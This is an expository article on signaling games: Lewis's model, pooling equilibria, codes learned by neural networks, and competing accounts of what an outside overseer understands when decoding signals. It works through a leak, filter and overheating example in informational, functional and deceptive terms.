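# What it means to understand a signal in learned signaling games

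## Signaling games, learned codes and decoding tables

A signaling game is a model of communication between two agents that start with no common language. The sender observes the state of the world and transmits a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and both are rewarded according to how well the act suits the state. Over many rounds, they can settle on a regular use of the signals. Philosophers have studied the game since the late 1960s because it is one of the simplest settings in which a sound or a mark might acquire a meaning. More recently, computer scientists have trained neural networks on versions of it, and the networks develop codes that no human designed. A person who oversees such a system without taking part in the game may want to know what the signals mean, but it is not obvious what would count as knowing this.

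### Lewis's model

David Lewis introduced the signaling game in his 1969 book *Convention*, in reply to W. V. Quine's attack on the idea of conventions of meaning. He began with a case much simpler than language. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston hangs one lantern in the tower if the British army is coming by land and two if by sea. Paul Revere, who can see the tower but not the army, prepares the defenses accordingly. The two men want the same outcome and agree on what to do in each case.

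*Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) presents a formal version of the signaling game in which the sender's rule maps states to signals and the receiver's rule maps signals to acts. Together, the rules map states to acts, and payoffs depend on which act is paired with which state. A learned code is a pair of such rules produced by training.

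Lewis was interested in pairs of rules that form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can earn more by changing only its own rule. The equilibrium is strict if an agent that makes such a change always earns less. In a game with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, each agent has four possible rules, which gives sixteen combinations. Both agents earn 1 for the right act and 0 otherwise. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (Huttegger, 2007) tabulates the average payoffs, which are 1 for two combinations, 0 for another two and one half for the remaining twelve. The two combinations that earn 1 are strict equilibria, and Lewis called them signaling systems. In a signaling system, each state has its own signal and each signal leads to the right act.

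Four of the combinations that earn one half are also equilibria, though not strict ones. The sender transmits the same signal in both states, and the receiver performs the same act regardless of the signal. Using one signal for several states is called pooling. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, because the receiver would ignore any distinction the sender began to make, and a receiver that began to respond to signals would still get the same signal in both states. With three or more states there is also partial pooling, in which the sender uses one signal for some states but distinguishes others.

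Swapping the two signals in both the sender's and the receiver's rules leaves every payoff in a signaling system unchanged. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, takes this symmetry to make meaning in the game purely conventional. It also means that an outside overseer can't tell which of the equivalent codes a pair has adopted from the physical form of the signals or the payoffs of the game, and has to examine the agents or watch them play.

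### From rational players to trained networks

Lewis's players were rational, and each knew a good deal about what the other knew and wanted. He took beliefs and intentions for granted, as Paul Grice's theory of what speakers mean also does. Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who works with evolutionary models, showed in 1996 that the game does not need them. He replaced rational choice with the replicator dynamics, a standard equation for evolution in a large population:

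dp(A)/dt = p(A) [U(A) − U]

Here p(A) is the share of the population that uses strategy A, U(A) is the average payoff to that strategy, and U is the average payoff in the whole population. A strategy spreads when its payoff is above average. In the two-state game with equally likely states, almost every starting mixture of strategies leads to one of the two signaling systems, and which one depends on the starting mixture.

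Individual learning can also produce a signaling system. In the model that Skyrms describes, the sender has an urn for each state, filled with balls that stand for signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, filled with balls that stand for acts. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state to choose a signal, and the receiver draws one from the urn for that signal to choose an act. If the act suits the state, each agent adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn. Neither agent needs to know that it is playing a game with another. In the simplest game, this learning process provably converges to a signaling system with probability one.

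Skyrms first called the emergence of meaning a "moral certainty", but withdrew the claim in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a later chapter of the same book. Suppose one of two states occurs 90 percent of the time. A receiver that always performs the act suited to the common state earns 0.9 without any communication, while one that starts to heed signals, among senders that ignore the state, earns only 0.5, so a population can remain without communication. With three equally likely states, 4.7 percent of simulation trials ended in partial pooling, with the right act performed two thirds of the time. Simulations, though not a proof, suggest that a small rate of random mutation dislodges partial pooling in the three-state game. Mutation is less reliable when one of two states is much more common than the other. If senders and receivers mutate at the same small rate, mutation removes pooling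 only while the common state's probability is below about 0.79. Above that, as in the 90 percent case, some populations reach a signaling system and others settle into pooling. A code that merges states may therefore be a stable product of the process that made it.

Machine-learning researchers took up the game around 2016. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) describes the usual version. The sender is a neural network that receives an object as a list of numbers and produces a message, which is a signal made of several symbols. A second network receives the message and a handful of candidate objects, then picks one of the objects. Both networks receive a reward if the choice matches the sender's object. The messages mean nothing before training, during which an optimization procedure adjusts both networks' internal weights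 to make reward more likely.

Networks ordinarily learn by passing an error backwards through every step of a computation, but a discrete symbol interrupts that flow. This obstacle affects the codes that result. There are two common remedies. In REINFORCE, the sender draws a symbol from its current probabilities, and the training step raises or lowers the probability of that symbol according to the reward that followed, much as in the urn model. Gumbel-Softmax replaces the discrete choice with a smooth approximation during training, so that the receiver's error can reach the sender.

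Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, compared learning from reward with learning from the receiver's error on a harder task. The sender saw a few worked examples of a rule for transforming a colored grid and emitted eight symbols from an alphabet of thirty-two; the receiver had to apply the rule to a new grid. When training mixed simple and compound rules from the first step, the sender that learned from reward alone drifted toward the same message whatever it saw, and the pair solved only 2.3 percent of three-step transformations that had not appeared in training. Capone identifies this collapse as the extreme case of a pooling equilibrium. As one would expect from Lewis's game, once messages carry no information the receiver learns to ignore them, and the sender then earns nothing by varying them. Starting training with single operations raised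 the figure to 15.8 percent, and adding a term to the sender's objective that favors messages that depend on what it sees raised it to 15.0 percent. Codes trained on the receiver's error did not collapse under any order of training.

In some recent experiments, agents adapt without weight updates. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), two copies of a commercial language model play Lewis's game and adapt by reasoning over a record of earlier rounds. Because these agents have already been trained on human language, the assumption that signals start out without meaning is weaker for them than for networks that begin with random weights.

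### A leak, a blocked filter and an overheating machine

*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) analyzes a small game that is useful for comparing accounts of meaning. The game, called the bottleneck, has three equally likely states but only two signals, and the sender and receiver always earn the same amount. The payoffs below come from the paper. The labels are only illustrative and describe a machine in which a monitoring unit is the sender and a control unit is the receiver.

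| State | Patch | Throttle | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Blocked filter | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Overheating | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the code studied here, the sender transmits M1 when there is a leak or the filter is blocked, and M2 when the machine is overheating. The receiver responds to M1 by patching and to M2 by shutting down. It never throttles, even though throttling is the best act for a blocked filter.

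The code is a strict equilibrium because either agent would earn less by changing its rule alone. If the receiver's rule is fixed, the sender earns 7 from M1 and 2 from M2 in a leak, 4 and 0 with a blocked filter, and 0 and 10 with overheating, so switching signals lowers its payoff in every state. If the sender's rule is fixed, a leak and a blocked filter are equally likely when M1 arrives, so patching earns the receiver 5.5 on average, throttling 3 and shutting down 1. When M2 arrives, the machine is certainly overheating, so shutting down earns 10, throttling 5 and patching 0.

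The pair averages 7 per round with this code. Without signals, the receiver could do no better than shut down every time, for an average of 4, and with a third signal the pair could average about 7.67. Shea and colleagues, following Skyrms, note that two signals cannot do better than 7. Because there are fewer signals than states, no signaling system is possible, and partial pooling is the best available outcome.

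Other partial poolings would also last. By the same arithmetic, the pair could use one signal for leaks, answered by patching, and the other for blocked filters and overheating, answered by throttling. Or they could use one signal for blocked filters and respond to everything else by shutting down. Each of these codes earns 6 and is also a strict equilibrium, so an overseer who knows the exact payoffs and knows that training has settled still cannot deduce which states the sender merges.

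### Two correct tables for one code

The natural thing for an overseer to do is to record many rounds and write down what goes with what. A decoding table is a list that pairs each signal with a description in the overseer's own language. For the machine, one such table reads:

| Signal | Description by state | Description by act |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Leak or blocked filter | Patch |
| M2 | Overheating | Shut down |

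There are two correct decoding tables here, one pairing signals with states and the other pairing them with acts. Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, make the general point that an external observer can assign a signal one meaning by estimating what the sender probably perceived and another by estimating what the receiver will probably do. The next question is whether anything in the game favors one table over the other.

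Lewis classified signals by which agent deliberates. If the receiver deliberates about how to respond while the sender simply reports, the signal is indicative, a signal *that* something is so. If the sender deliberates and the receiver simply responds, the signal is imperative, a signal *to* do something. Lewis called a signal neutral when both descriptions fit. This test cannot classify M1, because both agents in the example follow fixed rules without deliberating. Huttegger concludes that signals in games this simple refer to pairs of a state and an act, and that an observer who calls them reports or commands is adding an interpretation. *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* (Godfrey-Smith, 2012) brings into the discussion of these games the philosopher Ruth Millikan's term "pushmi-pullyu", for contents that describe and instruct at once.

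An overseer who knows the payoffs and can rely on the agents being at equilibrium can infer either table from the other. From the table of states, the overseer can work out that the receiver will patch on M1, because patching is the best response to an even chance of a leak or a blocked filter. The table of acts allows the reverse inference, using the sender's interests. But both inferences depend on the equilibrium, which changes when someone modifies the system. If engineers install a control unit that throttles on M1, the table of acts becomes wrong, while the table of states stays correct as long as the sender keeps its rule. If the sender instead starts using M2 for blocked filters, the table of states becomes wrong and the table of acts stays correct. An overseer with only one of the tables would therefore miss one of these changes.

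A decoding table can also miss information that a learned code carries. Capone tested how well messages identify the rule behind them, using 239 families of grid transformations. The test fitted a decoder on half of the recorded episodes and tried it on the other half. Exact lookup, the simplest decoding table, succeeds only if the identical message appeared in the half used for fitting. Nearest-neighbor decoding assigns a new message to the family whose recorded messages differ from it in the fewest positions. Chance accuracy was 0.4 percent. For the code learned from reward, both methods identified the family in 9 percent of cases. That code used about 50 messages for all 239 families, so it pooled many families under the same message. For the code learned from the receiver's error, lookup identified the family in 22 percent of cases and nearest-neighbor decoding in 42 percent. This second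 code rarely uses the same message twice for a family, but a family's messages resemble one another, and a table with one row per message doesn't record that resemblance.

Zubek and colleagues argue that treating meaning as a mapping between signals and things has held the field back, because much of human language does not work that way. The leak-and-filter code is small enough that two short mappings describe it completely. Their objection applies instead to whether having these mappings is all there is to understanding the code.

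### What fixes a meaning, and what it takes to grasp it

Theories differ on what makes M1 mean what it does. Planer and Godfrey-Smith observe that theories of meaning have tended to privilege one end of the exchange, grounding meaning either in what senders are trying to communicate or in how receivers interpret a sign, whereas the sender-receiver model treats the mutual adjustment of the two as basic. Other accounts ground meaning in how a signal changes the probabilities of states, or in its place in a practice. These are all claims about the agents and their world, and they could be settled without an overseer.

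The other question is what it takes for a person to understand that meaning, whatever fixes it. Even if everyone agreed that M1 means "leak or blocked filter", they could disagree about whether an overseer who can recite the phrase understands the signal, or must also be able to predict what the receiver will do, use the code, or say what would make a given transmission of M1 a mistake. Agreement on this second question would not settle the first either. Two overseers might both hold that understanding requires being able to explain why the code succeeds, but give incompatible explanations.

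The receiver is a hard case for any account of what it means to understand a signal. It patches whenever M1 arrives, and it plays the game as well as the sender's messages allow. Yet it has never observed a leak or a filter, and its rule only links M1 to patching. If the receiver understands the signal, its understanding is practical and consists in responding well. The overseer is in nearly the opposite position, because someone with both tables can describe the code in words but may be unable to act on it.

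Success in the game is also limited evidence of shared understanding. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) trained agents that took turns as sender and receiver but could not observe one another's circumstances. Pairs always reached the best possible payoff, but in some pairs the sender would have responded to its own signal with a different act from the one its partner correctly performed. This is possible because two agents need only one working code in each direction, and the codes need not match. The mismatch did not lower their payoffs together, but they could not establish successful coordination with a new partner. An agent's skill may therefore be specific to one partner and one role.

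An overseer comes to the code from outside, with habits formed elsewhere. Planer and Godfrey-Smith suggest that people detect signs too readily, with responses formed on words, diagrams and maps, and that they readily describe marginal cases in terms that apply only to these clear ones. The English word "leak" implies much that is not in the monitoring unit's rule. The overseer may also need different information from the code than the receiver does. Skyrms considers an arrangement in which a third party eavesdrops on the game and acts on the signals for its own payoff. An overseer who orders replacement filters would be in a similar position, and after M1 that overseer would face even odds that a filter is needed. The receiver also loses something when M1 pools the two states, but it has one act that works tolerably in both.

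## What a signal tells about the world: informational content

An overseer who orders replacement filters needs to know how likely it is, given M1, that the filter is blocked. Accounts of informational content start from this kind of evidence and identify what a signal conveys with how it changes the probabilities of states or acts. As Shea and colleagues explain, "change" means only that a state's probability given the signal differs from its overall probability. It does not mean that the signal causes the state, since M1 does not cause leaks.

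### From certainty to changes in probability

In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, the philosopher Fred Dretske set the strict condition that a signal carries the information that something is the case only if its probability is 1 given the signal and less than 1 without the signal. M2 meets this condition for overheating, whose probability rises from one third to 1. M1 does not carry the information that there is a leak, because the probability of a leak rises only to one half. It does carry the information that there is a leak or a blocked filter, because the probability of one or the other rises from two thirds to 1.

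Dretske's full definition, quoted on the philosophy blog The Informational Turn, makes both probabilities relative to background knowledge. Two overseers can therefore get different information from the same signal. Suppose a technician has just replaced the filter, so it cannot be blocked, and leaks and overheating are equally likely. For an overseer who knows this, M1 raises the probability of a leak from 1/2 to 1, while an overseer who doesn't know it learns only that there is a leak or a blocked filter.

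Dretske's requirement of certainty is hard to meet. If the monitoring unit mistakenly sends M1 once in every hundred cases of overheating, about 0.5 percent of M1 signals come from an overheating machine. By his definition, M1 then no longer carries even the information that there is a leak or a blocked filter. Stegmann (2018), in *The Content of Animal Signals*, reports that most writers on the subject think such strict relations rarely hold, and that a second group of theories requires only that a signal make a state more or less likely.

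Skyrms's account belongs to this second group. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, builds up the definition in steps. First, divide the probability of a state given the signal by its probability overall. The ratio is above 1 if the signal makes the state more likely and below 1 if it makes the state less likely. Then take the logarithm to base 2, which turns these cases into positive and negative numbers and gives zero if the signal makes no difference. Repeating this for every state produces a list of numbers, or vector:

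⟨log2[P(S1 | M) / P(S1)], log2[P(S2 | M) / P(S2)], …⟩

Skyrms calls this vector the informational content of signal M about the states. Replacing the states with acts gives a second vector, for the signal's information about the receiver's response. If a signal reduces a state's probability to zero, Skyrms sets that state's entry to minus infinity.

*Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals* (LaCroix, 2025) describes information-theoretic tools of this kind as standard in work on signaling games. The idea may be older than Skyrms's use of it. Isaac (2018) argues that it was already implicit in ordinary information theory, which many people think measures only the amount of information and not its content, and traces it to Alan Turing's secret work at Bletchley Park.

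### The content of M1 and M2

In the leak-and-filter code, each state has a probability of one third before any signal arrives. After M1, a leak and a blocked filter each have a probability of one half, 1.5 times as high as before, and log2(1.5) is 0.585. After M2, overheating is certain, three times as likely as before, and log2(3) is 1.585.

| Signal | Leak | Blocked filter | Overheating | Quantity of information |
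|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.585 | 0.585 | −∞ | 0.585 bits |
| M2 | −∞ | −∞ | 1.585 | 1.585 bits |

The last column is the average of the entries in the row, with each entry weighted by the probability of that state given the signal:

Σ P(S | M) log2[P(S | M) / P(S)]

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. States that the signal rules out have zero weight, so they add nothing to the sum. For M1, the sum is half of 0.585 plus half of 0.585, or 0.585 bits. For M2, only overheating contributes. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities, so M1 provides a little over half of that.

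The quantity is much less specific than the vector. In the alternative code, the sender has one signal for leaks and another for blocked filters and overheating. These signals also carry 1.585 and 0.585 bits, but they group the states differently, and the sender and receiver earn 6 per round instead of 7. Averaging over signals loses still more detail. In either code, a signal carries an average of 0.918 bits about the state, out of the 1.585 bits needed to identify it every time. This average is called mutual information, and Stegmann makes the related point that content in the ordinary sense is not an average over everything a system might do.

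The vector for acts is slightly different. The receiver patches in two thirds of rounds, shuts down in one third and never throttles. M1 makes patching certain, which gives an entry of 0.585, and rules out shutting down. M2 makes shutting down certain, with an entry of 1.585, and rules out patching. Throttling has a probability of zero with or without a signal, so its ratio is undefined and the vector omits it. M1 therefore carries 0.585 bits about the state and the same amount about the act, yet an overseer who receives it knows exactly what the control unit will do but has only even odds of guessing what is wrong with the machine. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, keep the two kinds of information apart and reserve the term "propositional meaning" for information about states.

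To turn the numbers into a statement, Skyrms removes every state marked with minus infinity, which the signal rules out, and joins the remaining states with "or". This gives "leak or blocked filter" for M1 and "overheating" for M2, the same descriptions by state as in the decoding table. *The flow of information in signaling games* therefore treats informational content as a generalization of propositional content, which is the special case in which a signal rules out at least one state. Birch points out that a statement obtained this way can never be false, because the sender never uses the signal in a state that it rules out.

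Many signals rule out no state, so the procedure yields no informative statement about them, although the vector still shows how they change the probabilities. Birch gives the example ⟨1.0, 0.26, −1.32, −1.32⟩. With four equally likely states, this vector corresponds to probabilities of about 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 after the signal. A receiver could make good use of such a signal, but the procedure yields only the statement that one of the four states obtains, which was already known. The same happens to M1 if the monitoring unit makes the occasional mistake described above. M1's vector becomes roughly ⟨0.578, 0.578, −6.07⟩ and its quantity of information falls only from 0.585 to 0.545 bits, but the procedure no longer yields "leak or blocked filter". The finite entry for overheating means that M1 no longer rules it out, but M1 still makes it about 67 times less likely than it was before the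 signal.

### A receiver that always picks the worst act

Suppose engineers replace the control unit with one that makes the worst available response to each signal, shutting down on M1 and patching on M2. The pair's average payoff falls from 7 to about 0.67, but the signals' content about the states does not change, because it depends only on the sender's rule and on how common the states are. The signals also still carry 0.585 and 1.585 bits of information about the acts, although M1 now indicates shutting down and M2 indicates patching.

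Skyrms discusses such a case, in which both sorts of information are at their maximum but the receiver always does the wrong thing. He accepts that it is natural to say the information has not been successfully transmitted, and he adds a standard for success that does not depend on anyone's intentions. When the signal gives perfect information about the state, transmission is perfect if the receiver acts as it would knowing the state directly. This standard concerns how the receiver uses the information, and it supplements the vector without changing it.

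Whether the case counts against the account depends on what content is meant to explain. The vector does not help explain why the two agents keep using M1, since it is the same in a code that works and in one that fails in nearly every round. But for an overseer who watches the signals to find out what is wrong with the machine, it is an advantage that the vector does not depend on whether the code works. M2 is as good a warning of overheating as before, and the warning is more urgent with this control unit.

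### When some states become more common

Content can also change while both agents keep their rules. Suppose better cooling reduces overheating to 10 percent of rounds, and leaks and blocked filters account for 45 percent each. M1 now arrives in 90 percent of rounds. Its entries for a leak and a blocked filter fall from 0.585 to 0.152, while M2 carries 3.32 bits instead of 1.585. Yet an overseer who receives M1 still faces even odds between a leak and a blocked filter.

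Suppose instead that overheating stays at one third, but better seals reduce leaks to one fifteenth of rounds and blocked filters rise to three fifths. Skyrms's vector for M1 is unchanged, because M1 still arrives in two thirds of rounds and still makes each of its two states 1.5 times as likely. For the overseer, though, the probability of a blocked filter after M1 has risen from 50 to 90 percent. The receiver would even do better to throttle on M1 than to patch, averaging 5.4 instead of 4.3.

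These two cases support Godfrey-Smith's objection to Skyrms's definition. A receiver decides what to do based on how probable each state of the world is. If a signal tells it those probabilities, it gains nothing by also learning how much they have changed, and the changes alone don't tell it what to do. Godfrey-Smith suggested that the content could instead be the list of the states' probabilities given the signal. The content of M1 is then ⟨0.5, 0.5, 0⟩ in the original game, stays the same when overheating becomes rare, and changes to ⟨0.1, 0.9, 0⟩ when leaks become rare.

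If a signal's content is instead the list of probabilities that the states have given the signal, then even a signal that changes no probabilities has content. Shea and colleagues, who adopt this definition, stipulate that such a signal has no informational content. Godfrey-Smith was less concerned. If the chance of rain is 50 percent on an average day, a forecast of 50 percent can still be informative, provided that the forecaster would have announced a different figure on other days. He also doubted that one has to choose between the definitions, since a signal can be related to the world in several ways that matter for different purposes. For an overseer who has to act, the list of probabilities is more useful than the list of changes. Anyone who also knows how common the states are can calculate either from the other.

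### Signals that the receiver ignores

A signal can carry information about the state without affecting the act. If the control unit always shuts down, which would be its best policy without signals, M1 and M2 still carry as much information about the states as before. The vector for acts does change, because shutting down is now certain whichever signal arrives, so both signals carry zero bits about the act. An overseer who has computed the vectors for both states and acts will notice that something is wrong.

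This check misses other cases. Suppose the control unit has its own temperature sensor and ignores the monitoring unit. It shuts down if the sensor detects overheating and patches otherwise. M1 still occurs with patching in every round, and M2 with shutting down. Both vectors are the same as in the original code, and so is any decoding table built from observation, but cutting the link between the two units would not change what the machine does.

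Calcott, Pocheville and Griffiths (2020), in *Signals that make a difference*, argue that Skyrms's measure captures the information a signal carries but not the flow of information through networks of agents, although he writes about both. Flow has a direction, from the sender towards the act, while mutual information is symmetric. In their simplest example, an organism's internal sender transmits the same signal along two channels, only one of which reaches the receiver. Both channels carry the same amount of information about the act, but no information flows to the act from the channel that doesn't reach the receiver.

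Calcott and colleagues argue that channels with no receiver matter in models where the network itself evolves, because a later change may connect them. This is their reply to the possible objection that such channels aren't signaling channels. They also describe a network in which both channels lead to the act and both are needed. A second feature of the environment determines which one is active. If that feature is present 99 percent of the time, one channel is active 99 percent of the time and the other is active in the remaining 1 percent, but by Skyrms's measure each carries one bit about the act.

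Their remedy is to hold the state fixed, set the signal to each of its values as often as it normally takes them, and measure how much the setting reveals about the act. They repeat this for every state and average the results. In the example with the unconnected channel, when one of the organism's two environments occurs 80 percent of the time, both channels carry about 0.72 bits by the original measure. Under intervention, the connected channel still carries 0.72 bits and the unconnected one carries none. The same procedure gives 0.918 bits for the original control unit and zero for the one with its own sensor, because sending M2 during a leak would not make that unit shut down.

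The criticism concerns only the quantity of information, and Calcott and colleagues expressly set aside Skyrms's account of content. They accept that a signal need only be correlated with states of the world to represent them. Causation matters when the aim is to explain why an organism responds as it does. They concede that the original measure is the right one for some purposes. For example, a predator that observes the unconnected channel learns as much about what the organism will do as one that observes the connected channel. An overseer who only wants to predict the machine is in the predator's position, but one who wants to change what the machine does by changing the signals needs to know the result of that intervention, and passive recording doesn't guarantee this, however extensive it is.

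### What the overseer knows

An overseer who knows the informational content of the signals knows how likely each state and each act is once a given signal has arrived. The following table lists all of these probabilities for the original code.

| | Leak | Blocked filter | Overheating | Patch | Throttle | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| After M1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
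| After M2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Skyrms's vectors follow from it by dividing the entries in each of the lower rows by those in the top row and taking logarithms.

A table that gives each signal a single label leaves out the probabilities of the states. "Leak or blocked filter" is a correct label for M1 both when the odds are even and when nine out of ten M1 signals come from blocked filters. Suppose that ordering a filter costs 60, and that being without one when the filter is blocked costs 100. Ordering after M1 is then worthwhile only if the probability of a blocked filter is above 0.6, so the overseer should order in the second case but not in the first, and can't tell from the label which case it is. Labeling each signal with its most likely state doesn't solve the problem, because with even odds neither state is more likely, and with odds of nine to one the label "blocked filter"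 would leave out the possibility of a leak. A translator who wants to preserve the probabilities might look for an English phrase that leaves its hearer with the same ones as the signal. For M1 with even odds, that would be something like "a leak or a blocked filter, with equal chances".

The table of probabilities is valid only for the conditions under which the overseer estimated it. When leaks become rarer, the row for M1 is wrong even though neither agent has changed. An overseer who has also recorded how often the sender uses each signal in each state can correct the row from the new state frequencies, without watching new rounds. The sender always transmits M1 for a leak or a blocked filter and never for overheating. Leaks now have probability 1/15 and blocked filters 3/5, so the probability of a blocked filter after M1 is 3/5 divided by (1/15 + 3/5), or 0.9. A change in either agent's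 rule can also make entries wrong, as with the decoding tables.

The overseer's choice of columns matters too. All three states in the example are faults, so someone who recorded only whether the machine had a fault would find that neither signal changed that probability and conclude that the signals carried no information. A signal also changes the probabilities of far more things than anyone would ordinarily include in its meaning, which is Stegmann's objection to probabilistic accounts. A vervet monkey's eagle alarm makes it more likely that an eagle is approaching, which is what researchers take the call to be about, but also that the caller has stopped foraging and that the eagle will catch less food. M1 likewise makes a puddle under the machine more likely. The definition doesn't favor the leak over the puddle, so the overseer has to choose what goes into the table based on their own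 interests.

An overseer who estimates these probabilities from a record of past rounds can also miss rare mistakes. If the monitoring unit sends M1 in one of every hundred cases of overheating, the mistake occurs once in 300 rounds on average, and a record of 100 rounds has about a 72 percent chance of containing no instance of it. The overseer would then enter a zero where the true probability is about 0.005, and would treat it as impossible that the receiver patches an overheating machine. The problem is much worse with trained networks, because their messages are longer. In Capone's grid experiment, the sender had about 1.1 trillion possible messages, far too many for an overseer to fill in a row for each one by counting.

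## How a signal can be false: functional and propositional content

If the monitoring unit mistakenly sends M1 while the machine is overheating, it seems natural to call the signal false. Informational content gives no basis for this, because the probabilities that define that content include such mistakes. To tell a false signal from an imprecise one, an overseer needs an account in which a signal's meaning can differ from what the signal correlates with.

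### Why correlation leaves no room for falsehood

The problem is clearest in cases of deception. Skyrms and Barrett describe birds that give alarm calls when they find food, so that the flock scatters and leaves more for the caller. They also describe female fireflies of the genus *Photuris*, which imitate the mating flash of *Photinus* females and eat the males that respond. Biologists regard both signals as deceptive. But if a signal means whatever it is correlated with, the call means "there is a predator, or I want your food", and the flash means "a receptive *Photinus* female, or a hungry predator", so both are true every time. The deceptive uses are also too common to dismiss as noise, since in some species most alarm calls are false.

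Fallis and Lewis, in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, point out that mimicry doesn't seem to qualify as deception on the traditional definition, which requires that the receiver be misled, because the receiver learns that it is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic, and this is true. They propose a new account of content on which mimicry does mislead. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an online essay, asks whether the firefly's flash is still deceptive once the males have adapted to the presence of predators and no longer update their beliefs in the wrong direction.

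One possible solution is to ignore states whose probability given the signal is very low, say below 1 percent. M1 would then mean "leak or blocked filter" despite the occasional mistake. Birch rejects this for reasons he takes from Dretske. Under such a threshold, a signal that makes each of two facts 99 percent probable would carry the information that each holds, but perhaps not that both hold, because the probability of both can be as low as 98 percent. Information would also no longer pass reliably along a chain of signals. And a threshold wouldn't help with the fireflies if mimics send a substantial share of the flashes.

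Skyrms does define misinformation, which a signal carries if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state. He calls a signal deceptive if it systematically carries misinformation and benefits the sender to the receiver's detriment. By his definition of misinformation, M1 carries it in every round, since during a leak it raises the probability of a blocked filter.

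Godfrey-Smith uses one of Skyrms's own examples to object to the definition of deception. The example is a game with three states. In two of them, the sender earns most when the receiver chooses a compromise act. The receiver earns 8 from the compromise but could earn 10 if it knew which of the two states it was in. The sender uses the same signal in both states, so the receiver chooses the compromise. Skyrms calls this universal deception. Godfrey-Smith replies that the signal means "state 1 or state 2", which is true, and that saying less than one knows is not deception. A satisfactory account of falsehood therefore has to distinguish false signals from true ones that leave something out.

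### Functional content

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes uses of a signal that help to maintain it from uses that would undermine it if they became more common. Male fireflies respond to the flash because it sometimes comes from a mate. If it nearly always came from a predator, they would presumably stop responding. Shea and colleagues use this distinction to define a signal's functional content as the states that help to explain why sender and receiver keep using the signal as they do.

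The idea comes from Millikan, who argued in 1984 that a sign's content depends on how its users act on it and on the conditions in which doing so has benefited them. Vervet monkeys run for cover when they hear a particular call, and this has helped them when there was a snake. The call therefore means "snake", even if most calls are false alarms. William Harms later connected Millikan's theory with signaling games. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* explains that, for Harms, a signal has "primitive content" if it both tracks a state and motivates behavior.

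For Shea and colleagues, signals have functional content only if the system is at an equilibrium that some selection process maintains, and a signal has it only if the receiver responds differently to at least one other signal. The calculation starts from a baseline, which is the average payoff when the receiver performs whichever single act is best without signals. For each state in which the sender transmits the signal, one subtracts the baseline from the payoff and multiplies the difference by the probability of that state given the signal:

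x(S) = P(S | M) × (payoff in S − baseline)

A state counts only if both agents earn more than their baselines in it. If they gain different amounts, the calculation uses the smaller gain. Dividing each result by the total then makes the entries sum to one. The entries measure how much each state contributes to keeping the signal in use, and are not probabilities.

In the leak-and-filter code, always shutting down gives the baseline payoff of 4. After M1 the receiver patches, which earns 7 if there is a leak, 3 above the baseline, and 4 if the filter is blocked, equal to the baseline. The functional content of M1 is therefore ⟨1, 0, 0⟩, or "leak" alone, while its informational content is ⟨0.5, 0.5, 0⟩. M2 means "overheating" on both accounts.

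Suppose patching a blocked filter earned 5 instead. The baseline would remain 4, the code would still be a strict equilibrium, and both agents would behave as before. But a blocked filter would contribute 0.5 × 1 and a leak 0.5 × 3, so the functional content of M1 would be ⟨0.75, 0.25, 0⟩.

| Payoff for patching a blocked filter | Informational content of M1 | Functional content of M1 | In words |
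|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ⟨0.5, 0.5, 0⟩ | ⟨1, 0, 0⟩ | Leak |
| 4.01 | ⟨0.5, 0.5, 0⟩ | ⟨0.997, 0.003, 0⟩ | Leak or blocked filter |
| 5 | ⟨0.5, 0.5, 0⟩ | ⟨0.75, 0.25, 0⟩ | Leak or blocked filter |

The middle row shows a weakness of the summary in words. Because the summary joins all the states with non-zero entries, it changes abruptly, although the vector changes smoothly with the payoff.

The summary determines whether a signal is true. If M1 means "leak", it is false whenever the filter is blocked, which is half of the time. Shea and colleagues' definition seems to imply this, but they describe a later example as their first in which a signal is sometimes false. A false M1 would not be deceptive, because patching a blocked filter leaves neither agent below the baseline.

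Blocked filters probably also help keep M1 in use. With a blocked filter, the pair gets 4 from M1 and would get nothing from M2, which is why the sender uses M1 in that state. This doesn't show up with the baseline used here, because the comparison is between signaling and no signaling. If we instead compared each payoff with what the pair would get by switching to M2, the gain would be 5 in a leak and 4 with a blocked filter, and M1's content would be about ⟨0.56, 0.44, 0⟩.

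Shea and colleagues concede that their baseline causes trouble when signals are costly. A code can then be an equilibrium even though both agents would do better without any signals, and in that case the signals have no functional content. They suggest that a more local baseline might help, but leave the question open.

Despite these difficulties, functional content distinguishes cases that correlation does not. M1 and M2 have no functional content when the control unit always picks the worst act, because the system is not at an equilibrium. They also have none when the control unit relies on its own temperature sensor, because it then does not respond to any signal.

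### False signals among mates and predators

Shea and colleagues find genuine deception in an example where males signal their quality to females. If a female mates with a high-quality male, both earn 2. If she mates with a low-quality male, he earns 2 and she earns nothing. If she refuses, both earn 1. Males can send a signal that reduces a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2.

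At one equilibrium, high-quality males always send the signal and low-quality males sometimes do. Females accept half of the males that send it and refuse all the others. A low-quality male that signals gains 1/2 on average from the females' responses, but sending the signal lowers his payoff by the same amount, so he has no reason to signal more or less often. Half of the signals come from high-quality males, so a female who receives one expects to earn 1 whether she accepts or refuses.

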